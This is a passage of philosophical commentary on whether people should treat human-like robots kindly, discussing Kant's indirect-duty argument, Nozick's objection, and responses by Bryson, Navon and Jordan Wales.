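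Robert Nozick raised a more general difficulty for Kant in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked why, if there is nothing wrong with hurting animals in itself, doing so should make someone who sees a clear line between animals and people more likely to hurt people. He also asked whether a person who enjoys hitting a baseball with a bat is in danger of doing the same to someone's head. A defender of Kant can answer that hurting animals is risky because animals, unlike baseballs, resemble people, for example by whimpering. If resemblance creates the risk, people could reduce it either by treating human-like robots gently, as Kant's followers recommend, or by making robots less human-like, as Bryson recommends.

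The argument also protects robots only as far as protecting them is good for humans. If smashing robots made a man more patient with his children, the argument would support his smashing them. It may be a reason not to torment a robot for fun, but it could never be a reason to rescue a robot from a fire before a person, because leaving someone to die would hardly preserve the rescuer's humane feelings.

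Treating robots kindly may guard against coarseness, but Navon points out that it could also make people more attached to robots. They might then spend on robots the time and money that Bryson wants for humans. To avoid this, Jordan Wales suggests that someone who feels empathy for a robot should redirect it to the unknown people whose conversations shaped the way the robot talks. He draws on Augustine's idea that people should direct their enjoyment of one another towards God.

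Navon accepts that redirecting a feeling in this way can work as a religious practice, but doubts that it solves the problem more generally. It is a lot to ask of a lonely man at the end of his day. Still, he could think of real people, including the badly paid workers who labelled the data, whose treatment Birhane and van Dijk want ethicists to discuss.
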